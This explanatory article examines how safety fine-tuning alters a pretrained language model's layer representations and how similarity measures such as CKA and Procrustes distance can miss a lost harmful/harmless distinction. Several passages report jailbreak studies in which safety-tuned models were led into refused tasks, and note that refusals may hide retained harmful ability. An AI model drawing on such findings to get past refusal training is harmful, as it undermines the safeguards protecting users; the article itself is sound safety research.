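# How safety fine-tuning data changes a pretrained model's representations, layer by layer

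## Pretraining, fine-tuning and the question of what remains

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Developers first pretrain the network on a very large body of text, much of it collected from the web. They then fine-tune it on far smaller sets of chosen examples, some of which are meant to make the model refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning starts from the weights that pretraining produced (the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes). How much of the earlier structure survives, and in which parts of the network, is an empirical question. It is also ambiguous, because people who say that fine-tuning "overrides" pretraining may mean any of three things.

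### Layers and hidden states

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that stacks many similar layers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token receives a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. Every layer takes in these vectors and computes an amendment to each. Part of the amendment comes from attention, which draws on the vectors of other tokens in the text. The rest comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one token's vector at a time. The layer adds the amendment to the vector and passes the sum on:

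$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector that enters layer $l$, and $F_l$ is everything the layer computes. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the output projection converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

The scheme is still used, with variations. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on an open model family with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, gives the update as $X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$. Here $X_l$ is a small stack of parallel vectors. The mapping $A_l$ mixes them to form the layer's input, $B_l$ mixes the vectors carried past the layer, and $C_l$ distributes the layer's output across the stack. With a single vector and all three mappings equal to 1, the update reduces to the simpler equation. Such a model has several vectors per token at each depth, so anyone comparing its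 layers also has to choose which vectors to compare or how to combine them.

A token's representation at a given layer, also called its hidden state, is the vector the model computes for it at that layer. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) studied a 12-layer version of BERT, an early transformer, in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* They wrote $h_i^l$ for the representation of word $i$ at layer $l$, and when the tokenizer had split a word into pieces, they averaged the pieces' vectors.

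Each layer adds its output to the input it receives, so changing the weights of layer 3 alters the input of every later layer. The representation at layer 20 can therefore shift even if the weights of layer 20 stay the same. Much of what the early layers contributed also remains in the representation at layer 20, unless something in between cancelled it. For this reason, comparing weights and comparing representations can give different answers about where a model changed.

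### From raw text to refusals

Pretraining adjusts the network's weights on real, unlabeled text so that the true next token becomes more probable. (BERT, an older type of model, learns to fill in masked words instead.) The network learns grammar, geography, arithmetic and lock-picking in the same way, because all of them help it predict text. Fine-tuning starts from the resulting pretrained weights.

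Supervised fine-tuning uses the same training procedure as pretraining, but on different text. Each example pairs a request with a response that the developers want, and training raises the probability of that response. Training on ordinary requests turns the pretrained model into one that follows instructions. Many safety experiments start from an instruction-tuned checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) that usually refuses harmful requests too. Their results do not necessarily apply to fine-tuning that starts from a pretrained checkpoint.

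Preference training uses comparisons between responses. *Large Language Models* (2026), a plain-language overview for engineers, describes the older form, in which developers train a separate reward model on human preferences. The language model then generates answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses the reward model's scores to update the language model's weights. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and dispreferred responses. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) gives the DPO objective, which rewards a model for making the preferred response more probable, and the other less probable, than the instruction-tuned model it started from did. Supervised fine-tuning makes no such comparison with the starting model. Preference training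 can also affect abilities it doesn't target. The overview reports that PPO lowered scores on some public language tests, and that mixing pretraining updates back in reduced the drop.

Any of these methods can adjust all the weights or only a few. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) freezes the existing weight matrices and adds to each chosen one the product of two thin matrices, training only the entries of those two. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank-4 adapter has 32,768. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) write in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that an adapter usually makes up less than 1% of a model's parameters. Removing the adapter restores the original model, but the representations can still change a good deal while it is in place.

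Safety fine-tuning uses the same training method as general fine-tuning, with different examples. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, drew 2,000 questions from a collection that people had written to provoke harmful answers. They had GPT-3.5-turbo rephrase each question as an instruction and write a safe response, then reviewed the responses by hand. "How do I break into a house?" became "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house", and the paired response is an apology, a statement that the model cannot help with anything illegal, and an offer of help with something lawful. A general example has the same form. It might ask how many fruits three apples and two oranges make, with "five" as the wanted response.

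Refusals are nearly all alike, unlike responses to general instructions, which vary as widely as the instructions do. Jain and colleagues took this to an extreme in the artificial language they built for their experiments, where the correct answer to every unsafe request is the same "null" token. They also point out that no single word makes a request unsafe. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "Design a cycle" and "Provide the history of bombs" are not, so a model has to respond to the combination of task and object.

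### How much data each stage uses

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data for every training stage of an open model family, so researchers can compare the safety data with all the other data used to train the same model.

| Stage and model | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, two DeepSeek-V4 models | 32 and 33 trillion tokens | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Pretraining, Olmo 3 | up to 5.9 trillion tokens | Ettinger and colleagues |
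| General fine-tuning, BERT on a reading-comprehension task | over 100,000 question-answer pairs | Merchant and colleagues |
| General fine-tuning, LLaMA and Falcon models | 20,000 instructions | Bianchi and colleagues |
| Safety examples added to those instructions | 100 to 2,000 | Bianchi and colleagues |
| All supervised fine-tuning, Olmo 3 Instruct | 2,152,112 prompts | Ettinger and colleagues |
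| Safety prompts among them | 110,295 | Ettinger and colleagues |

General fine-tuning sets can be even smaller. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite earlier work in which 1,000 examples were enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well. Olmo 3 Instruct uses far more data, and safety prompts make up about 5% of its supervised set and about 10% of its 259,922 preference prompts. If we assume a thousand tokens per example, the supervised set has roughly 2.2 billion tokens, or about one part in 2,700 of Olmo 3's pretraining data, and its safety prompts are equivalent to about one part in 50,000.

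Such ratios are a poor guide to how much effect the data has. Bianchi and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B with low-rank adapters and found that its responses became less harmful with as few as 100 safety examples among 20,000 others. Between 500 and 1,000 were enough for a substantial reduction. We can't tell from this behavioural result what changed inside the model.

Real training pipelines also don't always separate these stages. Jain and colleagues divide training into pretraining, then instruction fine-tuning, then safety fine-tuning, but the Olmo 3 team mixed safety prompts into the general fine-tuning set, so no checkpoint exists from just before the safety data was introduced. The team also included instruction data and reasoning traces in a 100-billion-token phase between the main pretraining run and fine-tuning. It then trained the Instruct model from a checkpoint that had already undergone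 supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning examples. Comparing Olmo 3 Instruct with the base model therefore measures the combined effect of two rounds of supervised fine-tuning and any later training, and doesn't isolate the effect of the safety prompts.

### Three meanings of "override"

A pretrained model might write a guide to breaking into a house when asked for one. Further training could "override" pretraining in the sense that it moves the model's representations away from their pretrained start. Researchers measure this by running a fixed set of texts, the comparison inputs, through both versions of the model and comparing the representations at each layer with one of several similarity measures. Further training on legal documents, for example, might make the layers add information about burglary law to the hidden states for this request. If the output projection gives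 that addition no weight, the model still writes the same guide, word for word. The representations have then moved without changing the behaviour, and the ability to write the guide still comes from pretraining.

If training instead altered only the output projection, the final vector that used to lead to the guide would lead to an apology. The model would go from complying to refusing, even though every hidden state on the same text would be identical to the pretrained model's.

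In a third sense, pretraining remains only if the finished model still depends on where it started. Suppose a fine-tuning set were so large, and so much like the pretraining text, that a network with random weights would end the same training with the same hidden states and the same guide. The pretrained model would barely change during this training, because it already fits the data, and it would answer as before. Yet its starting point would no longer matter, since any other start would have led to the same result. Detecting this requires a second training run from a different start, because comparing the model before and after training cannot reveal it.

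Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared performance, though not hidden states, after applying the same family of adaptation methods to Olmo 3 7B with random weights and with pretrained weights. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the best result was 1.1% from random weights and 67.6% from pretrained weights. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the figures were 26.6% and 68.5%. With adaptation data of ordinary size, then, these abilities depend very strongly on the starting weights. Accuracy scores cannot show how strongly the representations at each layer depend on them.

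The same researchers also tested altering the output projection in practice, by training only that final matrix of the pretrained Olmo 3 7B. Its accuracy on GSM8K was far lower than with other methods, so changing only the last step is evidently not enough for multi-step arithmetic. It might work better for refusals, which are short and nearly fixed text, but the experiments did not include them.

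### Why it matters for safety

Developers judge safety training mostly by a model's responses, but they cannot tell from a refusal alone whether the model has lost the ability to give the harmful answer. If training leaves most of the pretrained structure in place, the model is more likely to have kept that ability, and a disguised request or a little further training could bring the harmful answer back.

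Evidence from several years ago suggests that a fine-tuned model can retain information it no longer appears to use. Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on ordinary language tasks, then trained probes, small classifiers that take frozen representations as input, to recover grammatical and semantic information. One probe identified relations between words with an F1 score of 79.5 on the pretrained model. The score fell by only 0.75 points after fine-tuning on a task about whether one sentence follows logically from another. With random weights, it was 40.5 points below the pretrained score. Other studies had found that models fine-tuned in this way often rely on shallow cues, such as word overlap, and make little use of grammar, yet the probe could still recover grammatical information. BERT is small by present standards, the tasks had nothing to do with harm, and a successful probe does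 not prove that the model itself could use the information the probe recovers.

Jain and colleagues studied a setup closer to safety fine-tuning. They trained a small transformer on their artificial language, used DPO to make it answer unsafe requests with the null token, and then tried several artificial versions of jailbreaks, inputs built to get around a refusal. In 97.2% of attempts with the most effective kind, the network carried out the task it had been trained to decline. The least effective kind succeeded in 31.5% of attempts.

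Removing all the knowledge behind forbidden answers is not simple, because permitted answers draw on much of the same knowledge. A model that can give the history of bombs, for example, has to represent a good deal about bombs. Unlearning, one of the methods that Jain and colleagues compared, goes further than supervised fine-tuning by also making the unwanted response less probable, but they still describe the change to the MLP weights as minimal. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a more direct way to assess what remains. They measure how long a program, including any data or adapter weights it contains, is needed to bring a given model to a given level of performance. They suggest using this measure to estimate how much easier releasing a model's weights makes unsafe tasks, though their own experiments cover only harmless ones.

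## How two versions of a layer are compared

A similarity measure compares a layer's hidden states from before and after fine-tuning and produces a single number. That number depends on which texts researchers use as inputs, how they combine the vectors of each text's tokens, and which formula they choose. Several popular formulas can give a nearly perfect similarity score to a layer that has lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

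### From texts to matrices

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, used a fairly typical procedure to study 240 fine-tuning runs. For each of 290 comparison texts, Billa recorded both models' hidden states at seven depths, from a tenth of the way up to the final layer, and averaged the vectors of all the tokens at each depth, leaving out padding (dummy tokens that bring the texts in a batch to equal length). For each model, the averaged vectors at a given depth form a matrix with one row per text and one column for each number in the hidden state.

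Let $X$ be the matrix from the model before fine-tuning and $Y$ the matrix from the model afterwards, where row $i$ of each comes from the same text. The last step before scoring is to centre both matrices by subtracting each column's average from every entry in that column.

Each of these steps can hide a change. If the comparison inputs include no harmful requests, a change that affects only harmful requests cannot appear in the score, and if they include ten among 290, it will barely affect the score. Averaging over tokens can also shrink a change. If fine-tuning alters only the vector of the last token in a 50-token request, where the model begins its reply, the average moves by a fiftieth of that change. For studying refusals, it might be better to use the last token's vector alone.

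Both models also have to receive the text in the same format. Instruction-tuned models are trained with special markers around a user's message, so if only one model received the markers, the comparison would mix the effect of the markers with the effect of training.

A comparison can also skip pooling. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied how a system prompt, a standing instruction placed ahead of the user's message, changes the hidden states of 17 instruction-tuned models. Each row of their matrices is a token from a single question, and they average the scores over 100 questions. Their score describes how a model arranges the tokens within a question, whereas Billa's describes how it arranges whole texts relative to one another, so either can change without the other.

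### Five measures

The simplest measure compares the two vectors of each text directly. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(x_i, y_i) = \frac{x_i \cdot y_i}{\|x_i\|\,\|y_i\|},$$

usually averaged over the texts. The lengths of the vectors make no difference to it, but rotations do. If fine-tuning turned every vector by the same 90 degrees, the average would fall to 0, even though the texts kept exactly the same positions relative to one another.

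Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, measures the distances between all pairs of texts in each model, then correlates the two lists of distances instead of comparing $X$ with $Y$ coordinate by coordinate. With Euclidean distances, the result stays the same if one model's vectors all shift together, rotate together or grow by the same factor. Many studies use correlations between vectors instead of Euclidean distances. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) points out that this makes RSA sensitive to rotation.

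Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible across the texts. It then looks for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If $\rho_i$ are the correlations and $p$ is the number of columns in the narrower matrix, a common summary is

$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2.$$

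Any invertible linear transformation of a layer's representation leaves its canonical correlation analysis (CCA) similarity score unchanged, even one that stretches some directions a thousandfold and shrinks others. Two variants give minor directions less influence. SVCCA discards the directions with the least variance before computing the correlations, and PWCCA (projection-weighted CCA) weights each correlation by how much of the representation it accounts for.

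Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is now probably the most common choice. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing neural networks. For centred matrices its linear form is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There is a more intuitive way to read the formula. The matrix $XX^\top$ is a table of the dot products between every pair of texts in the first model, and $YY^\top$ is the same table for the second. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. It runs from 0 to 1, and shifts, rotations and uniform rescaling do not affect it. A score of 1 therefore doesn't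 mean that two layers hold the same vectors. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) makes this point about similar layers within one network: high CKA is evidence of similar geometry, which is a weaker claim than that one layer copies another.

Procrustes distance takes the best rotation of $Y$ onto $X$ (reflections count as rotations here) and measures what difference remains:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{R^\top R = I}\|X - YR\|_F, \qquad d^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\|X^\top Y\|_*.$$

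The last term contains the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Researchers usually centre both matrices and scale them to a Frobenius norm of 1 first. Shifts and overall size then do not affect the distance, which lies between 0 and $\sqrt2$, about 1.41.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that ignores rotations because they were mainly comparing networks trained from different random starting weights, where the numbering and orientation of the coordinates are arbitrary. A fine-tuned model begins as an exact copy of the pretrained one, so the two start with the same coordinates. Later layers also depend on particular directions, so a rotation at layer 10 would ruin the model's output unless the later weights changed to match. Cosine similarity therefore carries information here that it would not carry between unrelated models.

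CCA goes further and ignores every invertible linear transformation. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure that does this gives the same score to all full-rank representations when there are at least as many columns as inputs. CCA would therefore be useless with 290 texts and 768 columns, the size of BERT-base. Kornblith and colleagues also tested how often each measure correctly matched a layer in one network to the corresponding layer in another, using ten small image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Linear CKA was right in 99.3% of cases, and no CCA variant was right in more than 15.1%. That result contributed a lot to CKA's popularity, but the gap largely disappeared when they repeated the test on transformers, where all the measures did reasonably well.

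### A distinction disappears and the scores stay high

Suppose a layer has only two coordinates and there are four comparison inputs. Before fine-tuning, their vectors are (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). The first coordinate marks the language of the request, and the second is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. Fine-tuning sets the second coordinate to 0, so the vectors become (10, 0), (10, 0), (−10, 0) and (−10, 0). Nothing that reads this layer can now separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

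Both matrices are already centred. The product $X^\top X$ has 400 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while $Y^\top Y$ and $Y^\top X$ both have 400 and 0. So

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{400^2}{\sqrt{400^2+4^2}\times 400} = \frac{400}{400.02} \approx 0.99995.$$

For each text the cosine is $100/(\sqrt{101}\times 10)$, or about 0.995. The Frobenius norms are $\sqrt{404}$ and 20, so the squared Procrustes distance is $2 - 2\times 400/(20\sqrt{404})$, or about 0.0099, and the distance is about 0.10.

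| Measure | Changes that leave it unaffected | Score if nothing changed | Score on the four inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | rescaling of any vector | 1 | 0.995 |
| RSA with Euclidean distances | shift, rotation, uniform rescaling | 1 | 0.99999 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | shift, any invertible linear transformation | 1 | 0.5 |
| Linear CKA | shift, rotation, uniform rescaling | 1 | 0.99995 |
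| Procrustes distance, normalised | shift, rotation, uniform rescaling | 0 | 0.10 |

Only CCA drops sharply, because one of the two directions has nothing left to correlate with. But if fine-tuning had shrunk the second coordinate to 0.001 instead of 0, CCA would have been exactly 1. SVCCA would not detect even the complete loss if it kept 99% of the variance, the threshold Kornblith and colleagues used. The language coordinate alone accounts for 99.01% of the variance, so SVCCA would discard the other one at the start.

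Centring hides changes that shift every vector by the same amount. Suppose fine-tuning adds 3 to the second coordinate of all four original vectors, so that it becomes 4 for harmful requests and 2 for harmless ones. After centring, the matrices from before and after fine-tuning are identical, so CKA is 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0. Yet if a later layer triggers a refusal whenever the second coordinate is positive, the model now refuses all four requests. Comparing the column averages before centring would reveal the shift.

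### Why the largest directions dominate

Linear CKA weights each pair of directions, one from each representation, by the product of the variances along them. In the example, the language direction has 100 times the variance of the harmfulness direction in both representations, so it counts 10,000 times as much.

Usama and Chang derived a related result for small changes in general. If $Y = X + E$, where $E$ is the change, the terms proportional to the size of $E$ cancel between numerator and denominator, so CKA falls only with the square of that size. They regard this insensitivity to small perturbations as a strength, but it also makes small changes that matter harder to detect.

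In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested how much information a real language model can lose before similarity measures register the change. They took the last layer of a pretrained BERT-base and deleted its principal components (the directions of variation, ranked by variance), starting with the smallest. A probe measured how well the remaining representation separated positive from negative film reviews. They took the distance between BERT models pretrained with different random seeds as the smallest change worth noticing. CKA did not exceed that distance until 97% of the components were gone, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance exceeded it with about 85% of the components deleted and accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA with about 55% deleted and accuracy at 75%.

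PWCCA did best there, but it is also sensitive to the random seed used in pretraining. In the same study, the PWCCA distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models that differed only in that seed was larger than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. Small directions contain a lot of seed noise, so a measure that gives them more weight picks up more of it. Procrustes distance falls between CKA and PWCCA in sensitivity. Ding and colleagues attribute this to its formula, which adds up squared differences between singular values, whereas CKA uses their fourth powers.

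Local versions of CKA do not solve this problem. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula for one, CKNNA, which keeps only the pairs of texts that are among each other's $k$ nearest neighbours in both models. On the four inputs with $k = 1$, each text's nearest neighbour is the one in the same language both before and after fine-tuning, and the score is exactly 1.

CKA and Procrustes distance are insensitive to most of the same changes, so they can easily agree while both missing the same change. This makes their agreement weaker confirmation than it appears. Usama and Chang report a correlation of 0.99 between the two and treat it as a sign of robustness, while the correlation between CKA and cosine similarity was only 0.03.

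### Too few comparison inputs

Plain CKA also gives scores that are too high when there are fewer inputs than columns. With many columns, random vectors are almost at right angles to one another, so the table of dot products has large values on its diagonal, where each text is compared with itself, and small values everywhere else. Any two tables with this pattern are similar, whatever the texts were.

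Murphy and colleagues cite an approximation for the score of two matrices filled with unrelated random numbers. When both have $n$ rows and $d$ columns, it simplifies to

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{d+n+1}.$$

For 290 texts, this gives 0.73 with 768 columns and 0.93 with 4,096 columns, a common width in models of around 7 billion parameters. Real hidden states vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so their bias should be smaller, but a score of 0.93 from a few hundred texts is not good evidence of similarity by itself. The bias also grows with width, which makes raw scores from small and large models hard to compare.

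Removing the diagonal's influence corrects the bias. Kornblith and colleagues adopted an unbiased estimator in a later version of their paper. The corrected score ranges from −1 to 1, and unrelated data score near 0. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes a form that sets the diagonals to zero and processes the inputs in small batches to save memory.

Murphy and colleagues tested the correction by comparing two image networks with recordings of brain activity from people looking at pictures. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures hardly changed uncorrected CKA. Corrected CKA was zero for both shuffled and random data. On the unshuffled recordings, it was slightly positive for one type of brain scan and showed no alignment for the other.

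Using more inputs also helps. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between image models stabilised at about 10,000 images, and a version that emphasises near neighbours needed 30,000. It is easy to collect 10,000 texts, but a set of carefully written harmful requests is often far smaller, so the correction matters more there.

The uncorrected formula is still in use. *No Free Efficiency* gives it, as do Usama and Chang, who cite Murphy and colleagues on the bias. Usama and Chang's rows are the tokens of one question, and for unrelated random data with 30 tokens and 4,096 columns, the approximation gives a CKA of 0.99. They count a layer as changed only if its CKA falls below 0.95. Many of their layers do score below 0.95, so the bias cannot have hidden every change, but it could have hidden smaller ones.

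### Scores that fall while the function stays the same

CKA can also mislead in the opposite direction, by falling sharply when no information has been lost. Suppose fine-tuning sharpens the distinction between harmful and harmless in the four original vectors, raising the second coordinate from 1 to 100 and lowering it from −1 to −100. A classifier based on the sign of that coordinate gives the same answers as before. CKA nevertheless falls to 0.02, and the Procrustes distance rises to 1.27 out of a possible 1.41. CCA remains at 1 because stretching one coordinate is an invertible transformation. The low CKA reflects a large change in how the texts are arranged, but it does not show that the old information is gone.

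Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a general version of this. They leave a share $\rho$ of the inputs (at most half) where it is and move all the others a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, CKA between the original and the altered set approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}\cdot\sqrt{D}.$$

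Here $\bar{x}_S$ is the average vector of the inputs that stay, the denominator is the average squared length of all the vectors, and $D$ is the effective number of dimensions along which the data vary. If the two harmful requests in the example stay and the two harmless ones move away, $\rho$ is one half, $\|\bar{x}_S\|^2$ is 1, the average squared length is 101 and $D$ is 1.02, which gives a limit of 0.01.

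They then tried this on an image classifier with nine layers. Moving one class of images in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries between classes drove CKA towards 0, although a single linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving just one image out of about ten thousand far enough could have the same effect. They also trained a network to keep its outputs while its map of CKA scores between layers took on a chosen shape. The resulting maps included recognisable pictures of a Christmas tree and a sword, and accuracy, originally 85.9%, never fell below 85.3%.

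Davari and colleagues say that these deliberate manipulations may never arise in many applications, but some evidence suggests that milder forms occur unintentionally. When they trained a network to make all its layers look alike, it pushed part of one class far away from the rest, although the training did not specify this. They also cite earlier work in which a few dominant inputs produced a block pattern in the CKA maps of large networks. Safety training teaches a model to treat one group of inputs differently from all others, so it could plausibly shift a subset of the representations.

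CKA is also less suited to comparing models across several stages of training because, as Davari and colleagues note, it does not obey the triangle inequality. The change from the pretrained to the safety-tuned model, measured as 1 − CKA, can exceed the sum of the changes over the two training stages between them. Procrustes distance does obey the inequality, so it is better for tracking a model from stage to stage.

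### Testing the measures against behaviour

A measure of the distance between representations is most useful if larger distances correspond to larger differences in what a network can do. To test measures for this, Ding and colleagues gathered sets of representations that differed in known ways. They took the best-performing representation in each set as the reference and checked whether representations farther from it performed worse. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the representations by distance and by shortfall in performance gives the same order.

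| What varied among the BERT models | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe accuracy, question answering | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe accuracy, film reviews | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Probe accuracy, film reviews | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
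| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

The fourth row is the closest to a study of fine-tuning. Its 100 models were all fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT-base to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and they differed only in the fine-tuning seed. The distances between their representations were related to accuracy on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words suggest the wrong answer, even though the researchers computed those representations on ordinary sentences.

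In the last two rows, where both seeds varied, the correlations were weak for all three measures, and for sentences involving numbers they were not statistically significant at most layers. Procrustes distance has a slightly higher average over the six rows (0.580) than CKA (0.557) or PWCCA (0.544). The text models had at most 12 layers, and none of the tests involved refusals. *ReSi* (2024) has since provided a public benchmark of this kind, with code and models, to help researchers choose a measure for their application.

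### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is narrower than a similarity score because it tests for one property that its designer has chosen, such as whether a request is harmful. A probe for harmfulness would classify all four inputs correctly before fine-tuning and do no better than chance afterwards.

In *Transferred Discrepancy*, Feng, Zhai and colleagues (2020) defined a distance based on this idea. They train one probe on each representation for the same task and measure how far the two probes' predictions differ. Suppose the probes are linear and trained with squared error to predict 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. The probe on the original vectors predicts the labels exactly, while the other can do no better than predict 0 for every text, so the average squared difference is 1. If the task is instead to identify the language, the difference is 0, so the distance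 between the same two representations depends on the task.

Feng and colleagues also proved that, for two representations of equal width, the average of this distance over random tasks is proportional to $1 - R^2_{\text{CCA}}$. The random tasks weight all directions equally, regardless of variance. This helps explain why CCA was the only measure in the first table that changed greatly when a small but useful coordinate was lost.

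Usama and Chang found a similar gap between probe and CKA results in 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They used probes to classify which of five kinds of system prompt a model had received, based on the difference between its hidden states with and without the prompt. Accuracy was above 85% at every layer and averaged 97.8%, against 21% for guessing, while CKA between the two sets of hidden states ranged from 0.88 to 1. So even where the prompt barely changed the geometry of the hidden states, the change was systematic enough for a probe to identify the kind of prompt.

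A probe trained on the pretrained model and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned one tests whether the information is still in the same place. A new probe, trained on the fine-tuned model's hidden states, tests whether the information is there at all. If the old probe fails and the new one succeeds, fine-tuning has moved the information without erasing it. A probe also needs a baseline, such as the same network with random weights, which Merchant and colleagues included in their work on BERT.

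The main drawback of probes is that someone has to think of the property first. A sparse autoencoder can suggest properties that nobody listed. It encodes a hidden state $h$ as a much longer vector $f$ that is mostly zeros, and then rebuilds the hidden state from it:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training makes $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while penalising the size of $f$, for instance by minimising $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j |f_j|$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the hidden state, and researchers interpret it by looking at the texts that activate it. One might respond to legal language and another to requests for weapons. Researchers can apply the same dictionary to a model before and after fine-tuning to see which features became more or less active. Usama and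 Chang describe this as a natural extension of their work, because CKA cannot identify the features that change.

However, a dictionary trained on the pretrained model may have no entry for a direction that only fine-tuning introduced. Any such direction ends up in the reconstruction error, which is worth checking for both models. Training a separate dictionary for each model avoids this problem, but the entries of the two dictionaries then have to be matched. Sparse autoencoders also share some of CKA's bias towards high-variance directions, because they are trained to minimize squared error. In the four-input example, a dictionary with no feature for harmfulness would still account for 99% of the variance.

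### Baselines for a score

A model compared with itself has a CKA of 1, apart from rounding. Any fine-tuning will lower the score a little, so a reader needs to know how large a drop is normal. A second fine-tuning run from the same pretrained model, with the same data but a different random seed, shows how much of the change is due to chance. Some seed differences do affect behaviour, though. In the HANS comparison, accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% across models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

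Usama and Chang instead set their baseline by comparing split halves recorded under identical prompts. Those scores averaged 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. They describe their threshold of 0.95 as roughly 300 standard deviations below that average, but by their own figures it is about 16, which is still a wide margin. This kind of baseline shows what score to expect when the representations haven't changed. Murphy and colleagues shuffled the rows of one matrix, which shows what unrelated representations would score.

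Comparing a trained network with an untrained one of the same architecture shows how much similarity comes from the inputs and the design alone. Kornblith and colleagues found that image networks trained on different datasets had similar early layers, and that untrained networks resembled them much less. But Davari and colleagues found relatively high CKA in the early layers between a trained image network, an untrained one and one trained on random labels, even though the filters in those layers were drastically different. Given this mixed evidence, we can't safely assume that an untrained network will score low. If its CKA with the pretrained model is 0.8 at layer 2, then a CKA of 0.9 between the pretrained and fine-tuned models at that layer is weak evidence that the learned structure survived.

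The comparison inputs also need to be checked. Billa replaced the original set with random Wikipedia sentences and got the same ranking of the training objectives. Repeating the runs with three seeds on two of the models also preserved that ranking. For safety training, a more demanding check would use sets of harmful and harmless requests matched in wording and topic, and score each set separately. In a mixed set, differences in topic and language account for most of the variance, so a change in how the model represents harm can be as hard to detect as the second coordinate in the four-input example.

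## Which layers change in ordinary fine-tuning, and why

In most experiments with general fine-tuning, the layers near the output change most and the layers near the input change little. This rising depth profile (the amount of representational change at each layer, from input to output) is a common justification for freezing a model's lower layers or for placing adapters only in the upper ones. The profile may reflect where the model represents the new task, but training could also produce it simply by making larger weight updates near the output. The early studies did not separate these two explanations.

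### The finding in BERT

Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT-base on three tasks, then used representational similarity analysis (RSA) on 5,000 tokens from Wikipedia sentences to compare each layer with its pretrained version. After training on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the second-to-last layer still had a similarity of 0.84 to its pretrained version. After training on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension task, the representations stayed close to the pretrained ones up to layer 7 and then diverged steeply.

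The exception was dependency parsing, in which the model identifies the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. For this task, the representations began to diverge at layer 4 or 5. Merchant and colleagues suggest that parsing needs more layers because sentence structure is hierarchical. They found the result somewhat surprising, since probes can already recover a lot of grammatical information from the pretrained model. So even in this early study, the depth of the change depended on the task.

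The measured change also depended on the input text. The MNLI and SQuAD models' representations had changed much more on text from their own task than on Wikipedia sentences, so a profile based on general text can understate the effect of fine-tuning.

In *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) used CKA and found the same rising pattern in BERT and XLNet, a transformer that learns to predict words in varying orders. They fine-tuned both on four tasks, three with sentence pairs and one on sentiment. XLNet's top layers became so specific to each task that they resembled no layer of the models trained on the other three.

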